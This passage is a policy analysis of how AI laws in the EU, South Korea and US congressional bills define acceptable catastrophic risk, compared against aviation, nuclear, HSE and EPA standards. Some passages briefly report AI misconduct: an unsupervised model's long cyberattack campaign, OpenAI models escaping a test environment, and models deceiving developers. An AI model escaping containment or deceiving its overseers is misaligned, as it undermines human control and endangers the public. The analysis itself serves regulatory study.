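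The Commission can also point to Article 55 itself, which covers risks that stem from a model's "development". The two provisions are compatible if the duty begins when a provider puts a model on the market but also covers how the provider built and contained it before then. On that reading, a company could test a dangerous model in a poorly sealed environment without breaking the Act, and would have to answer for it only if it later put the model on the market. This reading fits the text fairly well, but the duty would not cover models that a company never releases.

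OpenAI and Anthropic accepted wider duties when they signed the Code, which applies throughout a model's life, including before release. That makes it awkward for them to argue that testing is outside the AI Office's authority. But the Code is a way of complying with the Act, and a voluntary commitment can't extend the Act to something it exempts.

### South Korea's similar duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also requires developers to mitigate risk but sets no acceptable level. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with a very large amount of computation. The accompanying decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. Developers must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science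 ministry. The act contains no casualty figure and does not prohibit releasing a system that remains dangerous. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

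## Bills before the US Congress: disclosure, approval before release, or limits on capability

Members of Congress have proposed stronger controls on frontier models than any state has enacted, but none of their bills had become law by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on disclosure and outside assessors. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from three House members, would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

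Any bill that hasn't passed when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The current Congress has shown little urgency. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

### From a June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June. Its sponsors were Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber abilities had motivated her to support the bill.

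The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft mostly borrowed the state definition of catastrophic risk, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that it did not require the harm to come from a "single incident". An unsupervised model's eight-month campaign against 300 companies could therefore have counted. The forum lists no difference between the two definitions on human oversight, so the draft probably excluded cyberattacks directed by people, as California's law does.

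Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

### What the July text counts as a catastrophe

The July text has the same harm threshold as California's law and restores the words "single incident", but it covers more cyberattacks. Its weapons item applies when a model gives assistance "that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or cyber weapon".

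This closes much of the gap in California's definition. In the earlier example, a gang used a model's malicious code to shut down a power grid. The attack seemed to fall outside SB 53 because people directed it. Under the July text, the code would probably be a cyber weapon, and the model's help in writing it would count.

The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", though. Suppose the model finds an unprotected administrator account and guides the gang through the grid's own control software. The gang has used no malicious code, so the developer could argue that there was no weapon. Lawmakers could prevent this argument by making the bill cover assistance with a cyberattack.

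The words "not publicly available" may be a bigger problem. If a competitor's model already gives the same help to anyone who asks, a developer could argue that this help is publicly available. California prevents a similar argument by not counting other foundation models as public sources. The July text has the same rule, but only in its exclusion for public *information*, whereas the weapons item covers *assistance*. A court could read the two provisions together and reject the argument, but adding a few words to the bill would settle the question.

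### Reporting incidents that hurt nobody

California requires a company to report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The July text lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident without that condition, so a company would have to report either event even if nobody was hurt.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, notes that only one of the four types of incident, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, requires harm. The June draft also covered incidents without harm, but it left out models that deceive their developers and gave developers 15 days to report. The July text gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened.

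OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this definition, if at least one of the models was large enough for the bill to cover. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, which looks like a loss of control, and the bill's exception for evaluations, like California's, applies only to deception.

Developers might have to report trivial events, because the bill doesn't define "loss of control". An agent that ran for ten seconds after a stop command might qualify. But that is a smaller problem than serious events going unreported, because officials can ignore trivial reports.

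A developer that failed to report would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Hiding a theft for 30 days could cost $30 million. SB 53 also sets a maximum of $1 million per violation but doesn't specify how to count violations.

The July text restricts false statements less than California's SB 53 does. It penalises them only in the published report on a model, the developer's registration with the government, and the reports that the largest developers file after an outside assessment. It penalises a false statement in the model report only if the developer made it knowingly. A misleading claim in an interview would not violate the bill, though it could violate SB 53.

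### Weighing benefits against risk

Unlike any state law, the July text has a test for how much risk is acceptable. It defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows that the June draft had already defined the same term.

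The simplest way to apply the test is to compare expected values. A model passes if

B > P × L,

where B is the model's yearly benefit, P is the yearly probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. The bill doesn't require this calculation, and an assessor could give extra weight to very large disasters.

Suppose a model brings $40 billion a year in benefits and could contribute to a pandemic that would cost $1 trillion. If the yearly chance of the pandemic is one in 200, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, well below the benefits, so the model passes. It would pass at any yearly chance below 4%. A 4% yearly chance comes to about one in three over ten years (1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 0.34).

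The acceptable level of risk rises with a model's benefits, so the most commercially successful models could carry the most risk. A model worth $2 billion a year, for example, would fail if its risk were above 0.2%.

The benefits test also differs from reasonable care. Suppose a $50 million filter would halve the chance of the pandemic, preventing an expected loss of $2.5 billion a year. A developer that left it out would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula but would pass the benefits test, because the model's $40 billion in benefits already exceed the $5 billion expected loss. A better test would also require every precaution that is worth its cost.

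The baseline also matters. If the company's previous model would provide $38 billion of the same benefits with almost no risk, the new model adds only $2 billion in benefits for $5 billion in expected losses. Releasing it doesn't seem worthwhile, but the model passes if the assessor counts its total benefits, and the bill is more naturally read that way.

Benefits should still count, because a model that speeds up vaccine research might prevent more deaths than it risks causing, and a rule that ignored this could lead to avoidable deaths. But a company can estimate benefits from its sales figures much more easily than the chance of a catastrophe. It also receives much of the benefit, while strangers bear most of the risk.

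### Assessors who can't insist

The benefits test would apply to "very large" frontier developers, meaning those that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, an outside assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess it at least every six months. The assessments would cover models the company uses only internally as well as those it releases.

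These assessors would check whether a developer followed its own plan, as the auditors in Illinois do, but they would also judge whether the plan was good enough. A company that promised only "appropriate" testing could get a bad report even if it kept that promise.

Assessors would also have a reason to be strict, even though developers would still choose and pay them. The department could revoke the licence of an assessor that had verified a model later found to fall short, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

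However, the July text doesn't require a developer to pass the test. The developer must tell the assessor what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the assessor must give an opinion on whether that is enough. The penalties are for failing to hire an assessor, cooperate or report. If an assessor concluded that a model's risk was unacceptable, the company could reply that it planned no changes and keep selling the model. It would face bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits, but no penalty for the risk itself.

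The department might be able to close this gap. The bill requires a new Under Secretary for AI Security to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and developers must comply with their frameworks. A rule could require every framework to include a promise not to release a model that fails the benefits test, which would make the assessment work as a limit on risk.

A developer would probably challenge such a rule, arguing that Congress gave the Under Secretary power over the contents of a document, not over the release of models. The challenge would have a fair chance of succeeding, because the US Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts must interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. The rule would still be easier to defend than a similar one in New York, where the office has no express power to set minimum requirements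 for frameworks.

### When the Commerce Secretary could block a model

The July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The test sets no numerical threshold and doesn't use the word "unreasonable".

It is unclear whether the harm itself must be imminent or only the risk of it. People usually call a danger imminent when the harm is about to happen. But the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a *risk* of harm, so, read literally, a "present" one is a chance of harm that exists now. On that reading, the invented company's model, with its one-in-200 yearly chance of a deadly attack, would qualify as soon as the company had it, and the Secretary could block almost any frontier model that carried a foreseeable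 and material risk.

A court would probably want more than that. Courts try to give every word some effect, and "imminent" adds almost nothing on the literal reading. The bill also calls these orders emergency orders, and lets the Secretary act without notice only if the risk is too imminent to allow notice. On a narrower reading, the Secretary might need evidence that terrorists had stolen the model or that criminals were already getting past its safeguards. *Congress moves at tech pace* seems to assume a similar reading when it objects that the government could "see a lot, but still only act on large events".

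The Secretary would follow these steps:

1. *Provisional order.* The Secretary can issue one after a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. *Hearing.* The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. *Final order.* The Secretary must make a written finding with reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding based on current facts.
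4. *Court review.* The federal district court in Washington can overturn a final order that is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

The standard of review gives the Secretary much of the power to decide how much risk is acceptable. A judge would ask whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and given sensible reasons, without deciding afresh whether the model was too dangerous. Under SB 1047, a court would have decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable. A political appointee can act faster than a court, but might also be lenient with a favoured company or punish a disfavoured one.

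Benefits are not part of the blocking test, so it can conflict with the assessors' test. A model could pass the assessment because of its benefits, and the Secretary could still block it. A model could also fail the assessment and stay on sale, because assessors would have to refer a failing model to the Secretary within 72 hours only if it also posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

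But the Secretary could block only models trained with enough computing power to count as frontier models. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise this threshold but not lower it. If Mythos was trained with less computing power than the threshold, the government could not have blocked it under the bill, even though Mythos was one reason Trahan supported the June draft.

### The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act

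Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Like the July text, the revised bill relies on outside assessors. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main proposals, with "no binding federal safety standards". The biggest change is that it would no longer override stronger state laws. It has no Republican sponsor, although Trahan says she is still talking with Obernolte.

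Schiff's MONITOR Act, also new, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would use independent assessors too, but a developer could not proceed over the regulator's objection.

An approval rule changes what happens when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 100 and another puts it at one in 100,000. Under the July FRONTIER text, the model stays on sale unless the Secretary has adequate evidence for an order, whereas an approval rule keeps it off the market until the company persuades the regulator to approve it. Approval can therefore be much stricter even if the law specifies no level of risk.

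Requiring approval before release would delay useful, harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Officials may be too cautious, because the public will blame them for approving a model that causes a disaster but will seldom notice the benefits lost when they delay one.

How strict an approval requirement is depends on what the company has to prove. A regulator could approve any model with a completed assessment, or could require strong evidence that the chance of catastrophe was below one in 100,000. Hashim and colleagues describe the approval requirement but mention no such figure in any of the three proposals. Without a standard in the statute, the regulator would have to set one, and a new administration could loosen it.

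They also write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to new models. The July FRONTIER text would instead make emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use informal pressure to hold back a release on that ground.

An older bill also sought federal review before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes legislation by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would have required developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme before their advanced models could be used in commerce. A requirement to take part would limit risk only if officials could refuse a model because of its evaluation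 results.

### The SAFE AI Act and limits on capability

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). The outline had become a discussion draft by early December, and Hashim considers it the strongest of the three proposals.

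The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This would go beyond every state law by making developers meet a standard they did not set themselves. The government could define that standard as a numerical limit, as certain test results or with a general phrase such as "unacceptable risk".

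The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The bounds could instead cover inputs to development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Limiting how fast a model's capabilities grow does not necessarily limit its risk. A model might improve quickly at mathematics without becoming more dangerous, while a small improvement in biology could be enough to help a novice finish making a pathogen. The best argument for limiting growth is that it allows time for testing. If models improve faster than anyone can test them, a company may not know how much risk its newest model poses, and no risk limit will work well without a decent estimate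 of that risk.

Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capability, since officials can check how much computing power a company used more easily than they can measure a model's general ability. But as algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models with the same computing power, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit.

Companies would also have to "specify" the bounds, according to the text quoted by Hashim and colleagues. This requirement would limit companies if CAISI could reject bounds that were too loose. Otherwise it would resemble SB 53, because each company would be promising to keep to a pace it had chosen itself.

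Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

### Shutting down a model because of what it can do

The AI Kill Switch Act uses a different test for blocking a system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it deemed a system capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

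"Capable" sets a test of ability, regardless of how likely an attack is. A model that contains the knowledge needed to make a pathogen is capable of helping with an attack even if its safeguards have stopped every attempt to misuse it. This test is easier to apply quickly because officials would not have to estimate the likelihood of an attack. But it would let them shut down a well-protected model that posed very little risk.

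| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What the developer must do about risk | How the government could block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced in the House | Follow its own plan; the largest developers also need outside assessments | Commerce Secretary finds a "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary released | Undergo outside assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department could block dangerous models |
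| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Get approval before release | Regulator withholds approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet government safety standards, and limits on capability growth if required | Commerce Secretary finds the danger unacceptable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Be able to throttle, suspend or shut down the system | Homeland Security deems it capable of "catastrophic harm" |
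| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed in September 2025 | Take part in federal evaluation | A model cannot enter commerce unless its developer takes part |

### Should companies help write the test?

AI companies are trying to shape these rules. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, which leaves out most cyberattacks directed by people. The July FRONTIER text is broader because it refers to cyber weapons. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants governments to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

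Lawmakers have good reasons to listen to developers, who know which tests give reliable results and which safeguards fail in practice. Anthropic's objection to the vague catch-all in SB 1047, for example, was useful. A company that supports a binding rule may also want protection from less careful competitors, and that protection can benefit the public too.

But a company benefits from a test that its own models will pass, so it might favour expensive procedures that it already follows and smaller competitors can't afford, or definitions that leave out its weakest area. Anthropic's comments on SB 1047 show both sides, since the company also asked for the limit on civil penalties before a disaster.

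Companies can advise on how to measure risk, but public officials should decide how much is acceptable. Outsiders can check a measurement method by repeating the test. Setting the acceptable level means judging how much danger other people should bear, and a company's technical knowledge gives it no special authority to do that.

### Would a stricter state standard survive?

Congress can override (preempt) state laws. The June draft would probably have blocked, for three years, any state ban like the one in SB 1047, because such a ban regulates the development of AI models.

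The July text is much narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in outside auditing, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this change won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the earlier version.

A ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk doesn't fall into any of those areas. The July text could therefore have restricted states' disclosure rules while leaving them free to adopt a stricter measure such as this ban. But a state could not have required developers to get approval before release, because the text specifically includes certification and "other approval" requirements.

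A developer could still have challenged a state ban. Courts sometimes strike down a state law that obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even if Congress hasn't expressly overridden it. The developer would argue that Congress had chosen to weigh benefits against risks, and that a state can't block a model that passes that test. This argument is serious but fairly weak against a bill that lists the areas it overrides and doesn't include limits on risk among them.

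The meaning of "new" is also unclear. SB 53 would survive if the word refers to laws that states adopt after the federal act, but parts of it might not if the word means obligations beyond those in the federal act. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another commentary on the bill, interprets the provision as barring states from passing new laws, but the bill's text also says that states may not "enforce" such obligations.

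The three current proposals avoid these problems because none would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed any of them as written, a state could still set its own limit on risk.

KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that state lawmakers introduced bills on 7 December that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. A moratorium would be a substantive limit, because it would prohibit a kind of development however carefully a company did it. But it would not set an acceptable level of risk for other models. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as self-improvement, since a company that uses a model to write some of the code for its successor is already using AI to improve AI.

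Newsweek notes that the June draft could conflict with some of these bills if Congress revived it. The July text would probably override any new state rules on audits and incident reports, but not the moratorium.

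## Laws in other fields that do set a level of risk, and whether AI law could

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors, industrial sites and air pollution all use numbers to decide how much risk is acceptable. But a company seldom breaks the law merely by exceeding the number, which usually appears in guidance or a policy statement. The company must instead comply with a rule written in words, the terms of a licence, or a limit on something inspectors can measure.

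### Aircraft: one in a billion

The US rule for large passenger aircraft requires manufacturers to make any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems "extremely improbable". It also prohibits designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. The rule gives no number, but *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), interprets "extremely improbable" as roughly one in a billion or less per flight hour. The guidance has no legal force, and a manufacturer may show compliance in another way. The rule itself is binding because airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified its design.

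The figure comes from accident records. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the target became fewer than one. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 possible system failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each was a hundredth of that target, or one per billion flight hours.

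Engineers show that a design meets the figure by combining the failure rates of its parts. If two pumps fail independently and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is one in 10 billion. The FAA says a calculation alone is generally not enough, and also expects engineers to use their judgment and justify every assumption.

The FAA doesn't require a probability where it can't get a believable one. For evacuation equipment, it requires particular design features instead, because too many factors affect how an evacuation unfolds. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts evidence of a disciplined development process.

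### Nuclear power: goals, not limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals in 1986. One is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. For everyday use, NRC staff rely on a figure of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for the chance of core damage (severe overheating of the fuel). Staff described this figure as a "subsidiary" objective (NRC 1997). The commissioners later told staff to state in the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

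Operators estimate how often core damage would occur with a probabilistic risk assessment. It lists events that could start an accident and multiplies the frequency of each by the chance that the safety systems fail. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and its backup power has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing when that happens. That sequence alone would cause core damage once in 20,000 years on average, which accounts for half of the one-in-10,000 figure.

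The binding requirements on the operator are its licence and the NRC's detailed safety rules. In March 2026 the NRC adopted optional rules for new reactors, Part 53, which give risk assessment a larger role. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). This resembles the EU's approach to AI, except that a reactor can't operate until the NRC has approved the application. In its response to comments on the rules, the NRC (2026) said that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough".

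### Britain: an upper limit, and a duty below it

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which HSE published in 2001, sets the line between tolerable and unacceptable at a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 for a worker and one in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

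HSE has a separate criterion for disasters. It treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year. This criterion is the closest match to the harm threshold in the American AI laws, although their threshold also counts serious injuries. The invented company from earlier sections, with its one-in-200 yearly chance of a deadly attack, would be at 25 times HSE's limit.

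AI lawmakers would need a criterion of this second kind, because limits on individual risk would hardly ever apply. If the company's model had a one-in-200 chance each year of leading to an attack that killed 60 people somewhere in the United States, it would add only about one in a billion to the average resident's yearly risk of death. That is about a thousandth of the level HSE considers broadly acceptable.

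HSE based the disaster figure on Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames where ministers judged the risk "just tolerable" after improvements. HSE describes all its figures as guidelines and admits that the limits on individual risk "rarely bite", since most industries keep risk well below them.

The duty that applies below the limits matters more in practice. British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually express as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under the leading case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a precaution costs £3 million and prevents an expected loss of £2 million, leaving it out would not be negligent under Learned Hand's formula, but a British employer would probably have to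 take it. In a prosecution, the employer also has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

This duty is less certain than a numerical limit. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance on what it means. In July 2026 the NRC proposed deleting a similar phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules while keeping the numerical dose limits. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said designers were trying to hit "a moving target", according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). HSE, by contrast, is republishing its framework and says it doesn't intend to change the principles.

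### Air pollution: turning a risk into an emission limit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out its approach to cancer risk in a rule on benzene, the EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989). It works in two steps:

1. *Decide what is acceptable.* EPA considers only health. It presumes that a risk is acceptable if the most exposed person has no more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of getting cancer from the pollutant over a lifetime.
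2. *Set the emission standard.* EPA then adds an "ample margin of safety", taking cost and feasibility into account. It tries to bring as many people as possible below one in a million.

Only the emission standard binds a plant. The operator has to control the plant's emissions, which an inspector can check, but does not have to prove anything about cancer.

EPA has said that its one-in-10,000 benchmark is not "a rigid line". In its coke oven rule, *National Emission Standards for Coke Oven Batteries* (Federal Register, 2005), EPA accepted a risk of two in 10,000, partly because fewer than ten people faced a risk above the benchmark. In 1989, EPA required no further cuts from one group of chemical plants because the risk was already two in 100,000, well below the benchmark, and spending another $200,000 a year would have reduced emissions by less than 1%.

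EPA adopted these numbers although it had limited confidence in its estimates, writing that the science "does not enable numerical risk estimates to be made with comparable confidence". To compensate, it made pessimistic assumptions, such as that a person breathes the highest concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. Uncertainty is therefore not by itself a reason to reject setting a numerical risk level for AI, although the uncertainty about AI is much greater.

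### What is different about AI

Without a record of AI-assisted catastrophes, developers can't calculate failure rates as aircraft engineers do. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that public authorities set an acceptable failure rate for each type of high-risk AI, as aviation regulators did for aircraft, and notes that no major jurisdiction has done so. This could work for tasks that a system performs many times. To be 95% confident that a filter fails less than once in 10,000 requests, a tester needs a feasible number of requests, about 30,000, without a failure. But the requests must resemble those of real attackers, and testers can't use this method to show that the yearly risk of a pandemic is below 1 in 10,000, because they would need about 30,000 years without one.

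Attackers also make risk harder to estimate, because they look for the weakest point and try again when they fail. The regulators with the best-known numerical risk levels mostly exclude attacks from them. The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage. The NRC doesn't require reactor designs to withstand attacks by enemies of the United States, and it covers other malicious acts in separate security rules. Those rules describe the kind of attacker a plant must be able to defeat, so nobody has to estimate how often one will come.

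AI lawmakers could copy this by requiring a model's safeguards to withstand, say, five experienced attackers for 500 hours. GPT-5.3-Codex would have failed that test, because its safeguards held out for only about ten hours.

AI models also change faster than aircraft. Airlines may fly a certified design for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, and a newly published jailbreak can quickly raise the risk of an existing model. A law that set a numerical limit for AI would have to specify how often developers must repeat their risk estimates and which events require a new estimate.

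### A worked example

Suppose a law prohibits a model from adding more than one expected catastrophe per 10,000 years. All the figures here are invented. Terrorists make two serious attempts at a biological attack each year, and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. A new model raises that chance to 1%. The model therefore adds

2 × (0.01 − 0.005) = 0.01

expected catastrophes a year, or one per century, which is 100 times the limit. A safeguard that removes 95% of the increase leaves 0.0005 a year, still five times the limit. The developer would need a safeguard that removes 99%.

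The result depends heavily on the two inputs, as the table shows.

| Inputs | Added catastrophes a year | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.01 | 100 times the limit | 5 times the limit |
| Attempts ten times rarer | 0.001 | 10 times the limit | Half the limit |
| Attempts ten times rarer, and the increase ten times smaller | 0.0001 | Exactly at the limit | One-twentieth of the limit |

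If attempts are ten times rarer, the developer may release the model with its safeguard. If the increase is also ten times smaller, it may release the model without the safeguard. Honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about either input, so a company that wanted to release the model could probably find experts whose estimates were low enough.

### Better estimates

Researchers have begun to make such calculations more systematic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the harm from each of a set of attack scenarios without AI. It then estimates how the harm changes when attackers use a model, based on the model's scores in hacking tests such as Cybench and BountyBench. It combines estimates from human experts and language models in a Bayesian network, which maps how the factors affect one another. Repeated random sampling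 from the network gives a range of results instead of a single figure. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method.

The risk from cyberattacks is easier to estimate than the risk from biological attacks, because criminals commit cyberattacks every day and researchers can check their starting estimates against real losses. For biological attacks, researchers have to guess even the number of serious attempts.

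The ranges can be very wide because errors multiply. If the number of attempts and the increase in success could each be ten times higher or lower than the best estimate, the highest result is 10,000 times the lowest. The paper therefore examines how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty, which at least shows where better data would help most.

A law would also have to specify how to combine estimates that disagree. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in 100 and another puts it at one in 100,000. The ordinary average is about one in 200, but the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to each factor of ten, is about one in 3,200. If the limit were one in 1,000, the model would fail under the ordinary average but pass under the geometric mean. The EPA uses an estimate that the true risk is unlikely to exceed, which suggests a cautious choice.

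### Per model, per company or for the whole industry?

How strict a limit of one in 10,000 a year is depends on whether it applies to each model or to the whole industry. If ten companies each have four models at the limit, the total risk could reach 0.4% a year, or about 4% over ten years. To keep the whole industry to one in 10,000, a regulator would have to limit each of the 40 models to one in 400,000. Aviation regulators divided their target among failure conditions in the same way, but the number of AI models keeps changing, and each new model would reduce the share of risk allowed to the others.

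The risks from different AI models also overlap. If four models give terrorists the same help, withdrawing one barely reduces the risk, and each developer can truthfully argue that its own model adds almost none. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers already measure added risk against different baselines.

The limit could fail if a company compares each new model with its previous one, because ten releases could each add slightly less risk than the limit allows and together add nearly ten times that amount. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring every model to be compared with a world without foundation models, as California's exclusion for public information partly does.

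### A number, a capability threshold, or neither

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) make the fullest case for a numerical level in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They argue that a number concerns the harm itself, whereas computing power and capabilities are only stand-ins for it. They say a number also lets regulators treat cyber and biological risks consistently, and doesn't go out of date when safeguards improve. Perhaps most importantly, it stops a company from deciding how much risk is acceptable after seeing its results. They consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the level.

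Companies have not set such a level of risk themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance and called on the developer to state a maximum probability and severity.

Koessler and colleagues also acknowledge serious objections to a strict limit: estimates of AI risk are unreliable, companies would have a reason to produce low ones, and someone has to decide how to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers. They therefore recommend using a numerical risk level mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions on those thresholds.

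Testers can measure whether a model crosses a capability threshold before anyone gets hurt. A developer can dispute an estimate of how many terrorists there are, but it is harder to dispute that novices completed a laboratory task with the model's help and failed without it. However, a capability threshold ignores how likely an attack is, so it may be far too strict or too lax. Many thresholds are also vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are not precise enough for consistent enforcement.

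The case for having neither relies on a general duty, such as reasonable care or ALARP. In the worked example, suppose a successful attack would cost $1 trillion and the safeguard costs $5 million a year. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $9.5 billion a year with the original inputs, and $95 million a year if both inputs are ten times lower. The developer has to install it either way, so a court could decide the case without resolving the experts' disagreement.

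*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that ALARP also helps with extreme risks. If a catastrophe could end humanity, the loss seems infinite, and even a tiny probability of it seems unacceptable. But ALARP doesn't fully avoid this problem, because no precaution is disproportionately expensive when the loss is infinite. Regulators would still have to treat the loss as very large but finite.

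A general duty also can't easily settle what to do when a developer has taken every affordable precaution and the risk is still five times what the public would accept. Britain combines an upper limit with a duty to reduce risk further where practicable. This combination would suit AI well. A regulator could choose the limit publicly and, as the EPA does, turn it into requirements that inspectors can check, such as a capability threshold and a test that the safeguards must pass. The experts' disagreement would then affect how strict the regulator made the test, but not whether a particular company had broken the law.

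## Three cases under each law: what a regulator would have to prove

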